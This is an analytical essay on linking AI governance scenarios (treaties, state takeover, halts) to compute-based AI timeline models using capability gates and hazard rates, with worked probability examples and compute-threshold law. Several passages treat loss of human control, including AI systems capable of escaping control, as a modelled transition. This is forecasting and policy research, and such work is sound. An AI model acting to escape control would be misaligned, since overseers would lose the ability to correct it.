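# Tying governance scenarios to measured technical progress in AI timeline models

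## Timeline models and governance scenarios

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over the dates at which AI systems reach stated abilities. A governance scenario is a sequence of governance regimes, with the events that lead from one to the next. A regime is the set of rules in force at a given time, such as voluntary company policies, national licensing or a verified international limit. Timeline models are based mostly on trends in hardware, spending and research methods, and governance scenarios on judgement about how companies and states behave. Both concern the same years, but different people have built them, largely independently.

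A well-known timeline model is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and in which year a developer could afford that much. Computing resources are usually called "compute", and the computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The research institute Epoch AI has published a summary of the method.

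Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. If training resembles what one brain does between birth and the age of 32, about 10^28 FLOP should be enough. If it resembles everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, the figure is about 10^41. She gave 65% of her weight to three estimates in between, at roughly 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, which differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system has improved it. To estimate when a developer could afford the training, she extrapolated three trends. Better methods double the efficiency of training every two to three years, the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and after 2025 the largest training budget doubles every two years. Together, these trends multiply the effective compute a developer can afford by about 2.5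 a year, so the 300-fold gap between 10^32 and 3 × 10^34 FLOP takes a little over six years to close. The model limits each trend, and caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. It gives a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

This calculation hardly accounts for politics. The closest it comes is the spending cap, which Cotra set by looking at past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She noted that the model probably overestimates the chance of early dates because of unforeseen bottlenecks, including regulation, but the model has no term for regulation.

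*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes several governance scenarios that can lead into one another. In one path through them, private companies develop AI with little interference until their systems start to matter for national security. The US government then takes charge and races to build superintelligence before China does. China threatens to sabotage the project, and the standoff comes to depend on each country watching the other's AI work closely. From there, the two sides move to a monitored agreement to stop. The path includes a cause for each step but, unlike a timeline model, no dates.

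### From compute to dates

Later modellers kept the basic method of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, treating compute as the main driver of ability and estimating when there will be enough of it. Her numbers have lasted less well. Cotra warned in the report that the estimates were "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her own forecast to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current views fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

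Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, starts *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* from the same idea that abilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. He adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, which brings better AI systems sooner. His main output is the length of the takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives it as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations, and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets anyone change the parameters.

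Epoch's own model, *GATE* (2025), links AI progress to the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which together raise effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). More effective compute automates a larger share of work tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested in AI. A single "social planner" makes every investment decision to maximise a representative household's consumption over time. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware to see how the projected dates change, but the model does not predict whether a government will do either. Epoch leaves regulations that would keep AI out of occupations such as judge or lawyer to future versions, and acknowledges that a single planner cannot represent companies competing with each other. The second omission matters here because racing between rivals drives most governance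 scenarios.

Timeline modeling and governance work remain separate even when one group does both. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises a model of when AI will take over programming. The group attributes part of the update's delay to its work on a separate post about domestic regulation.

### Scenarios without dates

Scenario writers had their own methods and reasons for avoiding dates. In their survey of the field, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) divided forecasting techniques into statistical ones, such as extrapolating a trend, and judgmental ones, such as polling experts. They placed scenario analysis in neither class and called it an "auxiliary" technique.

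The think tank Convergence Analysis argues that planners should test their strategies against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Experts disagree widely about AI, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, by one analysis, though another analysis of different AI questions rated them more favourably. A scenario in this sense is a combination of settings for a few important features of the world, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Hua and Belfield, studying EU competition law, chose features that combine in 486 ways. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 features that combine in more than 15 million ways, and used an expert survey to reduce them to four scenarios. The features often include the arrival date of advanced AI, which scenario writers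 assume and timeline modellers compute. For example, the economist Antonin Korinek's scenarios are general AI in about five years, general AI in about twenty, and business as usual.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has documented its procedure in unusual detail. Its researchers began with 25 features and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI agents speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether the United States and China have both launched large state projects to beat each other, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest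 into about ten stories, and had about 20 outside experts criticise the drafts.

CFG's scenarios run year by year. CFG considered giving them probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. It also drew training compute curves for every scenario, but it wrote the story first and fitted the curves to it. In the Diplomacy scenarios, for instance, a major AI incident occurs, and CFG then slows compute growth to match. A timeline modeller would instead start with the compute and ask how likely the incident was. CFG describes its research-automation figures as demonstrative and says the analytical value lies in comparing scenarios.

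The MIRI agenda, by Barnett and Scher, describes four political trajectories. *Light touch* is close to the present, with private companies leading and governments intervening little. In the *US national project*, the US government races to build the most advanced systems and gain unilateral control over AI worldwide. Under *threat of sabotage*, great powers slow one another's progress by threatening to interfere with it. This works only while each can see what the others are building and is able to sabotage it. In *off switch and halt*, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them to impose a moratorium that could last decades. Barnett and Scher call the four trajectories illustrative and expect the actual future to combine them. They openly favour the halt and regard the other three as reckless, so their risk ratings combine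 analysis with advocacy.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the light-touch scenario can last once private companies build systems that significantly affect national security, such as those able to create new weapons of mass destruction. This is their most useful passage for a modeller because it ties a political change to a technical one, though it gives no measurement or date. A modeller coupling the two would need to know which dangerous capabilities a government would want to control alone and when developers might reach them, which is one of the roughly 400 research questions in the agenda.

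### Capability, deployment and transformation

It helps to know what a forecast predicts before connecting a political event to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text language models mostly drafted under human direction and checking, separates three stages that the phrase "AGI by 2030" conflates. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment is when people use the ability in widespread products and workflows. The onset of societal transformation is when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

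The intervals between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and capable systems might speed up their own deployment, so the lag may be shorter this time. But the stages are still separate events. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

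The terms used in timeline forecasts make it easy to mistake the date a capability will exist for the date it will transform society. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, but her model computes the year in which a developer can afford to train it. Surveys have a related problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is presumably due to wording, since the same survey found large framing effects elsewhere, but part of it may reflect a delay between machines becoming able to do jobs and the economy using them to do so.

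Different policies respond to different stages. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should follow capability, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely available, whereas labour policy can wait for observed economic effects. But it is hard for a government to respond to the existence of a capability, because one company may have it for months before any official hears of it.

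### Where a gate comes in

The capability track is the part of a model that projects technical quantities over time, namely compute, algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute the same performance needs because methods have improved) and evaluation results. A gate is a condition on one of these quantities that affects whether, or how fast, a transition in the model can happen. For example, a model might rule out a state takeover of AI development until AI systems do half the work of AI research. A late-stage transition is a change of regime or control that forecasters expect only when AI is very advanced or close to it, such as a binding halt, a state takeover of development, a treaty, or a loss of human control.

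A gate is a claim about what officials will do, and it can be false. It is easy to confuse with two other things. The first is a technical threshold in a treaty or company policy, above which certain duties apply. Such a threshold is a rule inside a regime and does not explain what brought the regime about. The second is a planning trigger, which is advice about what officials ought to do. For example, Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise their assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than 50% of AI research.

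Early governance steps need not be conditional on measured capabilities. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks that set out stricter protocols for dangerous capabilities, many of which the companies' systems did not yet have. A voluntary policy is easy to adopt and can be rewritten next year. A reporting law mainly requires disclosure, and a legislature may pass one in response to an election or a scandal as readily as a benchmark result. Forecasters also have some record of such steps from which to estimate how often they happen.

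The late steps are expensive and hard to undo, and governments may have no reason to take them until the systems that would justify them exist. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, concede that the political will for one is currently lacking. A model that gives a state takeover a flat 3% chance each year ignores technical progress. Over ten years, it puts the chance of a takeover at about 26%, whether AI research has stalled or has produced systems that outperform every human scientist. It is hard to believe that a takeover would be equally likely in both cases.

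CFG's researchers solved the same problem with what is in effect a gate. They excluded every combination in which the US and China run an arms race but AI has not sped up AI research threefold, because they thought AI would otherwise be unlikely to become such a pressing national security issue. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is plausible but rests purely on judgement, and there are historical counterexamples: governments raced to build nuclear weapons and to reach the moon without any prospect that the technology would improve itself.

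Late-stage transitions are gated on capability for different reasons. Humans can lose control only to systems capable of escaping it, so a capability gate on that transition follows almost by definition. A treaty, however, only requires governments to sign it. Barnett and Scher point out that world leaders and AI companies could decide tomorrow to start building the off switch, and CFG lists public backlash, without tying it to any technical measurement, among the forces that make an international agreement more likely. A capability gate on a treaty is therefore a hypothesis about political behaviour. It may be wrong because fear could prompt a treaty before the capability exists, or because governments might not act once it does.

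Gates make a political change in a timeline model wait for a particular technical measurement. This lets a forecaster model different political futures for fast and slow technical progress, and update the forecasts of both progress and politics when a new measurement arrives. It also assumes that governments notice and act on the quantity the model uses to track capability.

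## Making a political transition depend on a technical threshold

A modeller can add governance to a timeline model by listing the possible regimes and estimating how likely each is to be replaced by another. Barnett and Scher's four trajectories, from light touch to a halt, could serve as the list. The world is in one regime at a time. Each possible switch between two regimes has a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the switch happens, given that it has not happened yet.

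Engineers model machine failures as moves between states. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes doing the same for companies that adopt AI. A system might be in normal operation, partial failure, major failure or repair. Each move between these states has a probability, or a rate if moves can happen at any moment. Perrier's example is a logistics company, where failure data from older machines can stand in for missing data on AI. Arms control is the nearest substitute for a treaty on superintelligence, but it offers few cases, so most of the rates in a governance model are guesses.

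Hazards add up over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year the total is 0.12, and the probability that the event happens within the year is about 11%. The general formula is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the total hazard over the period and exp(−H) is the chance that nothing has happened by the end of it. P is lower than H because the event can happen only once.

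### Step and smooth gates

A constant hazard rate ignores technical progress, which was the problem with giving a state takeover a flat 3% chance each year. A gate makes the rate depend on a measured quantity M(t), such as the share of AI research that AI systems do. With a step gate, the hazard λ(t) of moving from regime i to regime j is

λ(t) = h if M(t) ≥ θ

λ(t) = 0 if M(t) < θ

where θ is the threshold. If θ is 50% and h is 0.3 a year, a takeover is impossible until AI does half of the research. From then on, there is a 26% chance of a takeover in each year that begins without one.

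Statisticians have long used such switches to describe economies and financial markets. In a threshold autoregression, a series follows one equation while some variable is below a threshold and a different equation once it is above. Tong (2026), in *A Note on Threshold Principle, Artificial Neural Network Connections and Econometric Legacy*, recalls that he and K. S. Chan introduced a gradual version in 1986, and that econometricians later popularised it, often with a logistic curve. A gate with the same curve has the hazard

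λ(t) = h / (1 + exp(−k(M(t) − θ)))

The hazard is close to zero when M is far below the threshold, h/2 at the threshold, and close to h far above it. The slope k sets how abruptly the hazard rises. When k is very large, the hazard is nearly a step function of M, and when k is near zero, it is nearly constant.

The smooth gate allows the transition to happen before M reaches the threshold, which the step gate rules out. If M rises steadily and the hazard takes 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its full rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of such an early transition is about 10%.

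### Four roles of a threshold

Two modellers can choose the same quantity and threshold but mean different things by the threshold. It might be a necessary condition for a political transition, a trigger for it, a factor that raises its hazard rate, or a deadline for it.

A necessary condition allows a transition but does not cause it. For example, a lasting agreement to stop AI development needs some way of detecting violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement that states verify with devices built into computing hardware. The agreement holds if the devices expose a defector fast enough to limit its chance of winning the race. If states see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination and do not value victory too highly, one of them would need 3-to-1 odds of winning before defection looked rational. But states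 might not sign even if the hardware works, and Barnett and Scher's off switch would likewise go unused until governments had the political will to use it. The step gate fits this role well because the hazard is zero until the technology works and depends on politics afterwards.

A trigger is enough to cause the transition only if governments have already agreed to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", an international system that would block training runs above a critical amount of compute, and discusses several metrics that could set off a pause. A modeller would represent this with a very high h, so that the pause begins almost as soon as the threshold is crossed, and would add a separate hazard for the agreement between governments.

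A trigger is much harder to defend without a prior commitment. Sarma and colleagues caution against treating capability indicators as "trip wires". AI systems had already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically at any one milestone. They say this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute what crossing one means when it happens.

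Crossing a threshold can also raise the hazard of a transition that was already possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which several "Mythos moments", apparently named after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, convince the US government that AI is getting out of control. The government then seeks joint regulation with China. Each moment makes a deal more likely, though none produces it alone. A modeller might start with a hazard of 0.02 a year and double it with every shock, which gives 0.32 a year after four. This suits treaties better than a strict gate, because governments can sign one before any shock occurs.

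A deadline does the reverse, reducing the hazard to zero once the measure passes the threshold. For example, humans can no longer negotiate a halt if they have permanently lost control of AI. Gan calculates a less obvious deadline, which applies to keeping an agreement rather than reaching one. In this scenario, two rival countries pause AI development while one is six months behind, but their compute continues to double every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work, the extra compute lets it catch up with the leader's frozen systems faster the longer the pause has lasted. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

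The catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the breach and respond. If inspectors detect violations at a rate of m a month, their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw), so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive when the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start.

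Gan presents these inputs as illustrative, and the deadline depends on the assumption that the countries see being overtaken as a strategic loss in itself. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A government that cared only about who reaches that level first would have less reason to abandon the agreement.

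The same technical threshold can both help and hinder a political transition. AI that does most AI research might alarm governments into negotiating but leave them too little time to reach an agreement. A model that includes only the first effect would make rapid AI progress look good for diplomacy.

### Capability and its measured value

The measured capability, M(t), may differ from the true capability, C(t). An AI system that can escape human control can do so whether or not anyone has tested it, so a transition to loss of control should depend on C. Governments can act only on what they know, so a transition to a treaty should depend on M. M may lag behind C because companies keep results secret, or be wrong because evaluations contain errors.

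Governments may also interpret the same measurement differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between pausing and racing, based on how much harm they think a misaligned superintelligence could cause. Above a certain level of perceived harm, pausing can be rational even for a country that would probably win the race. In this model, better AI therefore leads to a pause only if it changes what governments believe about the danger. A modeller who makes the pause depend on a capability measure instead is assuming that those beliefs change as capability rises.

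### A treaty between two gates

An example with illustrative numbers shows how two gates interact. Gate 1 opens when AI becomes capable enough for governments to consider a binding treaty, and the hazard of a treaty is 0.3 a year from then on. Gate 2 closes the window for a treaty Δ years later, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives, because the example assumes that AI then advances too quickly for negotiators to keep up. The AI Futures Project places this milestone at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

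The total hazard while the window is open is 0.3 × Δ, so the chance of a treaty in time is

P = 1 − exp(−0.3Δ)

The chance is 45% with a gap of two years and 14% with a gap of six months. A forecaster who gives these two gaps even odds should average the two probabilities, which gives about 30%. Using the average gap of 1.25 years instead gives 31%, which is slightly too high because each extra month adds less to the chance than the one before. The error is much larger when the gaps differ more. With even odds on no gap and a gap of five years, the chance is 39%, but using the average gap of 2.5 years gives 53%.

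The formula uses the gap between the two gates but not their calendar dates, so gates in 2028 and 2030 give the same chance of a treaty as gates in 2034 and 2036. This is useful because forecasters are very unsure of the dates, and many of their errors affect both. For instance, a model that overstates current systems' capabilities may put both gates a year too early and still get the gap right.

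For this reason, a simulation should not draw the two dates independently. Suppose the average gap is 1.25 years and each date has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent, the window closes before it opens in 38% of runs. If they have a correlation of 0.95, this happens in 9% of runs. Independence also produces many runs with implausibly long windows, so it raises the overall chance of a treaty from 30% to 36%. Both models give the same distribution of dates for each gate, so a reader who saw only those distributions could not tell the models apart.

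Errors about the speed of progress do not cancel, because they change the time between the gates. Suppose the gates are six doublings apart on the same measure. If the measure doubles every four months, governments have two years. If it doubles every two months, they have one year, and the chance of a treaty falls from 45% to 26%. A regime that slows AI development lengthens the gap.

Delays shorten the usable part of the window. If officials learn six months late that AI has passed Gate 1, while Gate 2 depends on true capability, a two-year gap between the gates leaves them 18 months and a 36% chance of signing a treaty. A six-month gap leaves them no time. The same is true if a treaty takes at least six months to negotiate. The basic formula ignores these delays because its constant hazard allows governments to sign on the first day.

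Another transition can happen before a treaty and prevent it. Suppose that, in the same window, the US government might take over AI development at a hazard of 0.2 a year, and that this ends the chance of a treaty. The combined hazard is 0.5, and if either event happens, there is a three-fifths chance that the treaty comes first. The chance of a treaty is then 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.5Δ)), or 38% for a two-year gap instead of 45%. For a six-month gap, the possible takeover makes little difference because neither event is likely to happen so quickly.

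The scenario in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) has a gap in the middle of this range. *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the US and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as succeeding "only in the nick of time". With a hazard of 0.3 per year, a one-year window would give a 26% chance of an agreement.

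The scenario's writers are less hopeful. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical blog post by Friedman, reports that they individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening. If that were the chance of a deal in a one-year window, the hazard would be between about 0.03 and 0.16 a year. The comparison is rough, since the plan requires more than a signed deal, but it suggests that 0.3 is generous. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change the plan needs, when a real test of the plan would have to examine that change. Using a hazard rate does not answer this objection, but it states the assumption as a number that critics can dispute.

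Friedman also reports the project's estimate that the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, this is a hazard of about 6.5% a year. A model should include this possible exit from the treaty regime. In the two-year example, a 45% chance of signing a treaty becomes a 23% chance of signing one that survives intact for a decade.

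### A switch in who moves first

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, use a capability threshold to switch between two forms of governance. They model regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the other player responds. The firm chooses a strategy to maximise its return, which depends on how well its AI performs and on what regulation costs it. The regulator chooses rules to minimise a loss that represents the risks of AI. Each player's aim stays the same whoever leads, but the outcome can depend on who moves first.

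For example, suppose a firm would build recklessly under light rules and carefully under strict ones. Once a reckless product is in wide use, strict rules would leave the regulator worse off than light ones. If the firm moves first, it builds recklessly because it knows the regulator will then choose light rules. If the regulator moves first, it can set strict rules, and the firm will build carefully.

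Zhang and colleagues would let industry lead in ordinary civilian uses such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators struggle to foresee what firms will invent. The regulator would lead in safety-critical and military uses. They also propose that industry lead by default until AI passes a designated capability threshold, after which the regulator would take over. They argue that this more cautious arrangement is needed for large language models and their successors.

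In timeline-model terms, the threshold is a trigger that works immediately and with certainty. Zhang and colleagues recommend it but give no value or date for it. They also don't explain how a regulator that has been reacting to industry gains the power to move first, which is the hardest step for a forecaster. A timeline modeller could keep the two games as regimes and put a hazard rate on the move between them. Unlike a list of regimes, the games would explain why firms behave differently in each regime.

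### Gradual politics

Much political change does not happen at a sharp threshold. Governments can tighten rules in stages, and a treaty need not go from impossible to possible because of a single test result. Deadlines may not be sharp either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, distinguishing harm that people can contain easily, severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and a permanent loss of control. Only the last would clearly end the chance of a treaty. A severe but contained incident might make governments more willing to sign.

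The smooth gate can address much of this objection. *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations* (2020) proves that, for a class of regression models, any smooth, non-decreasing transition is equivalent to a hard threshold whose location is random. By the same logic, a logistic gate can represent either a hazard that rises gradually or one that changes suddenly at a threshold the forecaster cannot locate. The average hazard at any given moment is the same in both cases. Over a longer window the probabilities differ slightly, for the same reason that averaging over two gaps gave 30% and using the average gap gave 31%.

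In the treaty example, the smooth gate matters mainly when the window is short. With the 2.2-year rise described earlier, the chance of a treaty before a deadline two years after M reaches the threshold is still 45%, because the hazard that builds up before the threshold almost exactly makes up for the lower hazard just after it. For a six-month window, the same rise increases the chance from 14% to 18%, and a 4.4-year rise increases it to 25%. Whether governments start to act before the threshold therefore matters a good deal to a forecaster who expects a very short window.

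The logistic form adds one more unknown, the slope k, which is difficult to estimate. Tong warns that a reliable estimate needs many observations close to the threshold, and that with samples of moderate size, very different slopes may fit the data about equally well. If the hazard barely changes with M, the threshold itself can become impossible to locate with any amount of data. *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence* (2026) explains that in logistic models of this kind, the threshold's location drops out of the model as the slope approaches zero.

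A step gate has a milder version of the problem. *Identification by non-Gaussianity in structural threshold and smooth transition vector autoregressive models* (2024) points out that data can place a sharp threshold only between two neighbouring observations. If the measure was 1.00 in one period and 1.02 in another, every threshold between those values fits equally well. For a late-stage transition such as a binding halt, the range has no upper end because no government has yet signed one.

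The same shortage of cases limits estimates of h, so for now a forecaster has to choose θ, k and h largely by judgement. One way to make the choice of k easier to examine is to run the step gate at several thresholds, give each a stated probability, and average the results. The spread of thresholds then replaces the slope, and it is easier to argue about whether governments would act when AI does 30% or 80% of AI research than about how steep a curve should be.

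## Training compute and hardware as the measure

Most timeline models already project training compute, so it is an obvious first candidate for M(t), the measurement on which a gate depends. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, not a rate per second like a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

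*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because compute depends on physical goods. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas code and data are easy to copy. Compute is also easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

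Training compute is also known early. Heim and Koessler point out that developers work out the compute for an expensive run before they start it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. In the treaty example, officials learned six months late that a gate had opened. A gate on compute could avoid that delay if officials had access to the developers' figures.

### How analysts count it

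Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. For a standard language model, the compute in FLOP is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Analysts can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed they achieved.

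Companies with closed models often publish too little for either method. Epoch AI then estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how the two are related in models where it knows both. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute on each answer.

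A gate that relies on compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores is in effect a gate on those scores. If a better training method raises a model's scores, the model's estimated compute may rise even if its actual compute is unchanged.

### Growth and its physical limits

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold. Developers have increased compute by using more and better chips and training for longer. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

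Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

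The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used for frontier training. Leading developers can outpace chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total production once that share is large. Speeding up production would be difficult because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than the processors themselves.

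Developers also need data centres to house the chips. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. As of November 2026, the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest, the computing power of the largest site will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

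In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the possible bottlenecks to growth up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. A forecaster might therefore assume fivefold growth if the trend continues and 2.5-fold growth if training compute can grow only as fast as chip supply.

### Thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a model below the threshold can still be classified as a systemic risk based on benchmarks and other indicators.

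California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York enacted the same threshold. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew both federal measures in 2025, when the first models were passing that level.

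Illinois uses a revenue test instead. California combines the two measures, reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Accountants already audit revenue, and a revenue test spares small companies that could not afford to comply. As a gate, however, revenue would measure commercial success rather than technical progress. A new company could train a very capable model with investors' money before it had any customers, and an established one could double its sales without improving its models.

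Crossing one of these thresholds does not necessarily change the governance regime, but a developer may have to tell the European Commission about a training run that it never describes in public. Officials may therefore learn that a threshold has been crossed before outside forecasters do.

### How many models will cross

A fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many it will cover by estimating the world's supply of AI compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. They assumed that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, an average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest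 going to experiments and to running models for users.

They divided the training compute among models using a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023, in which the models in each tenfold size range together received roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Because the size of the largest model is uncertain, they varied its share of the year's training compute from about 5% to 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and obtained the following cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

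| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

Kumar and Manning also ran the model on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and some of the intervals are wide.

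Early results are consistent with the forecast. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 became the third that July, which already brought the count to the bottom of the forecast's range for the end of 2025. No publicly known model had passed 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The forecast allows for that, although its median for the end of 2026 is two such models.

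Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 projection ranges from about 10 models in the pessimistic scenario to about 80 in the optimistic one. Epoch's forecast and Kumar and Manning's both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so the true counts are probably higher for thresholds far below the frontier.

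Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would help a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but some models would always qualify, so a gate meant to open at a particular time needs a fixed threshold.

### Dating a 10^28 gate

Suppose a modeller sets a gate at 10^28 FLOP. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The gate is 20 times higher. If compute grows by a factor of g a year, the time to reach it is

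t = ln(20) / ln(g)

At fivefold annual growth, the crossing takes 1.9 years and falls in about May 2027. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes 3.3 years and falls in about October 2028. The starting figure matters less than the growth rate. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of that figure rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. If the true figure were half as large, the crossing would come about five months later at the faster rate and nine months later at the slower one.

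The date of the crossing also affects the chance of a treaty. If a treaty has a hazard of 0.3 a year after the crossing, and remains possible throughout, the chance of one by the end of 2030 is about two-thirds with the early crossing and just under a half with the late one.

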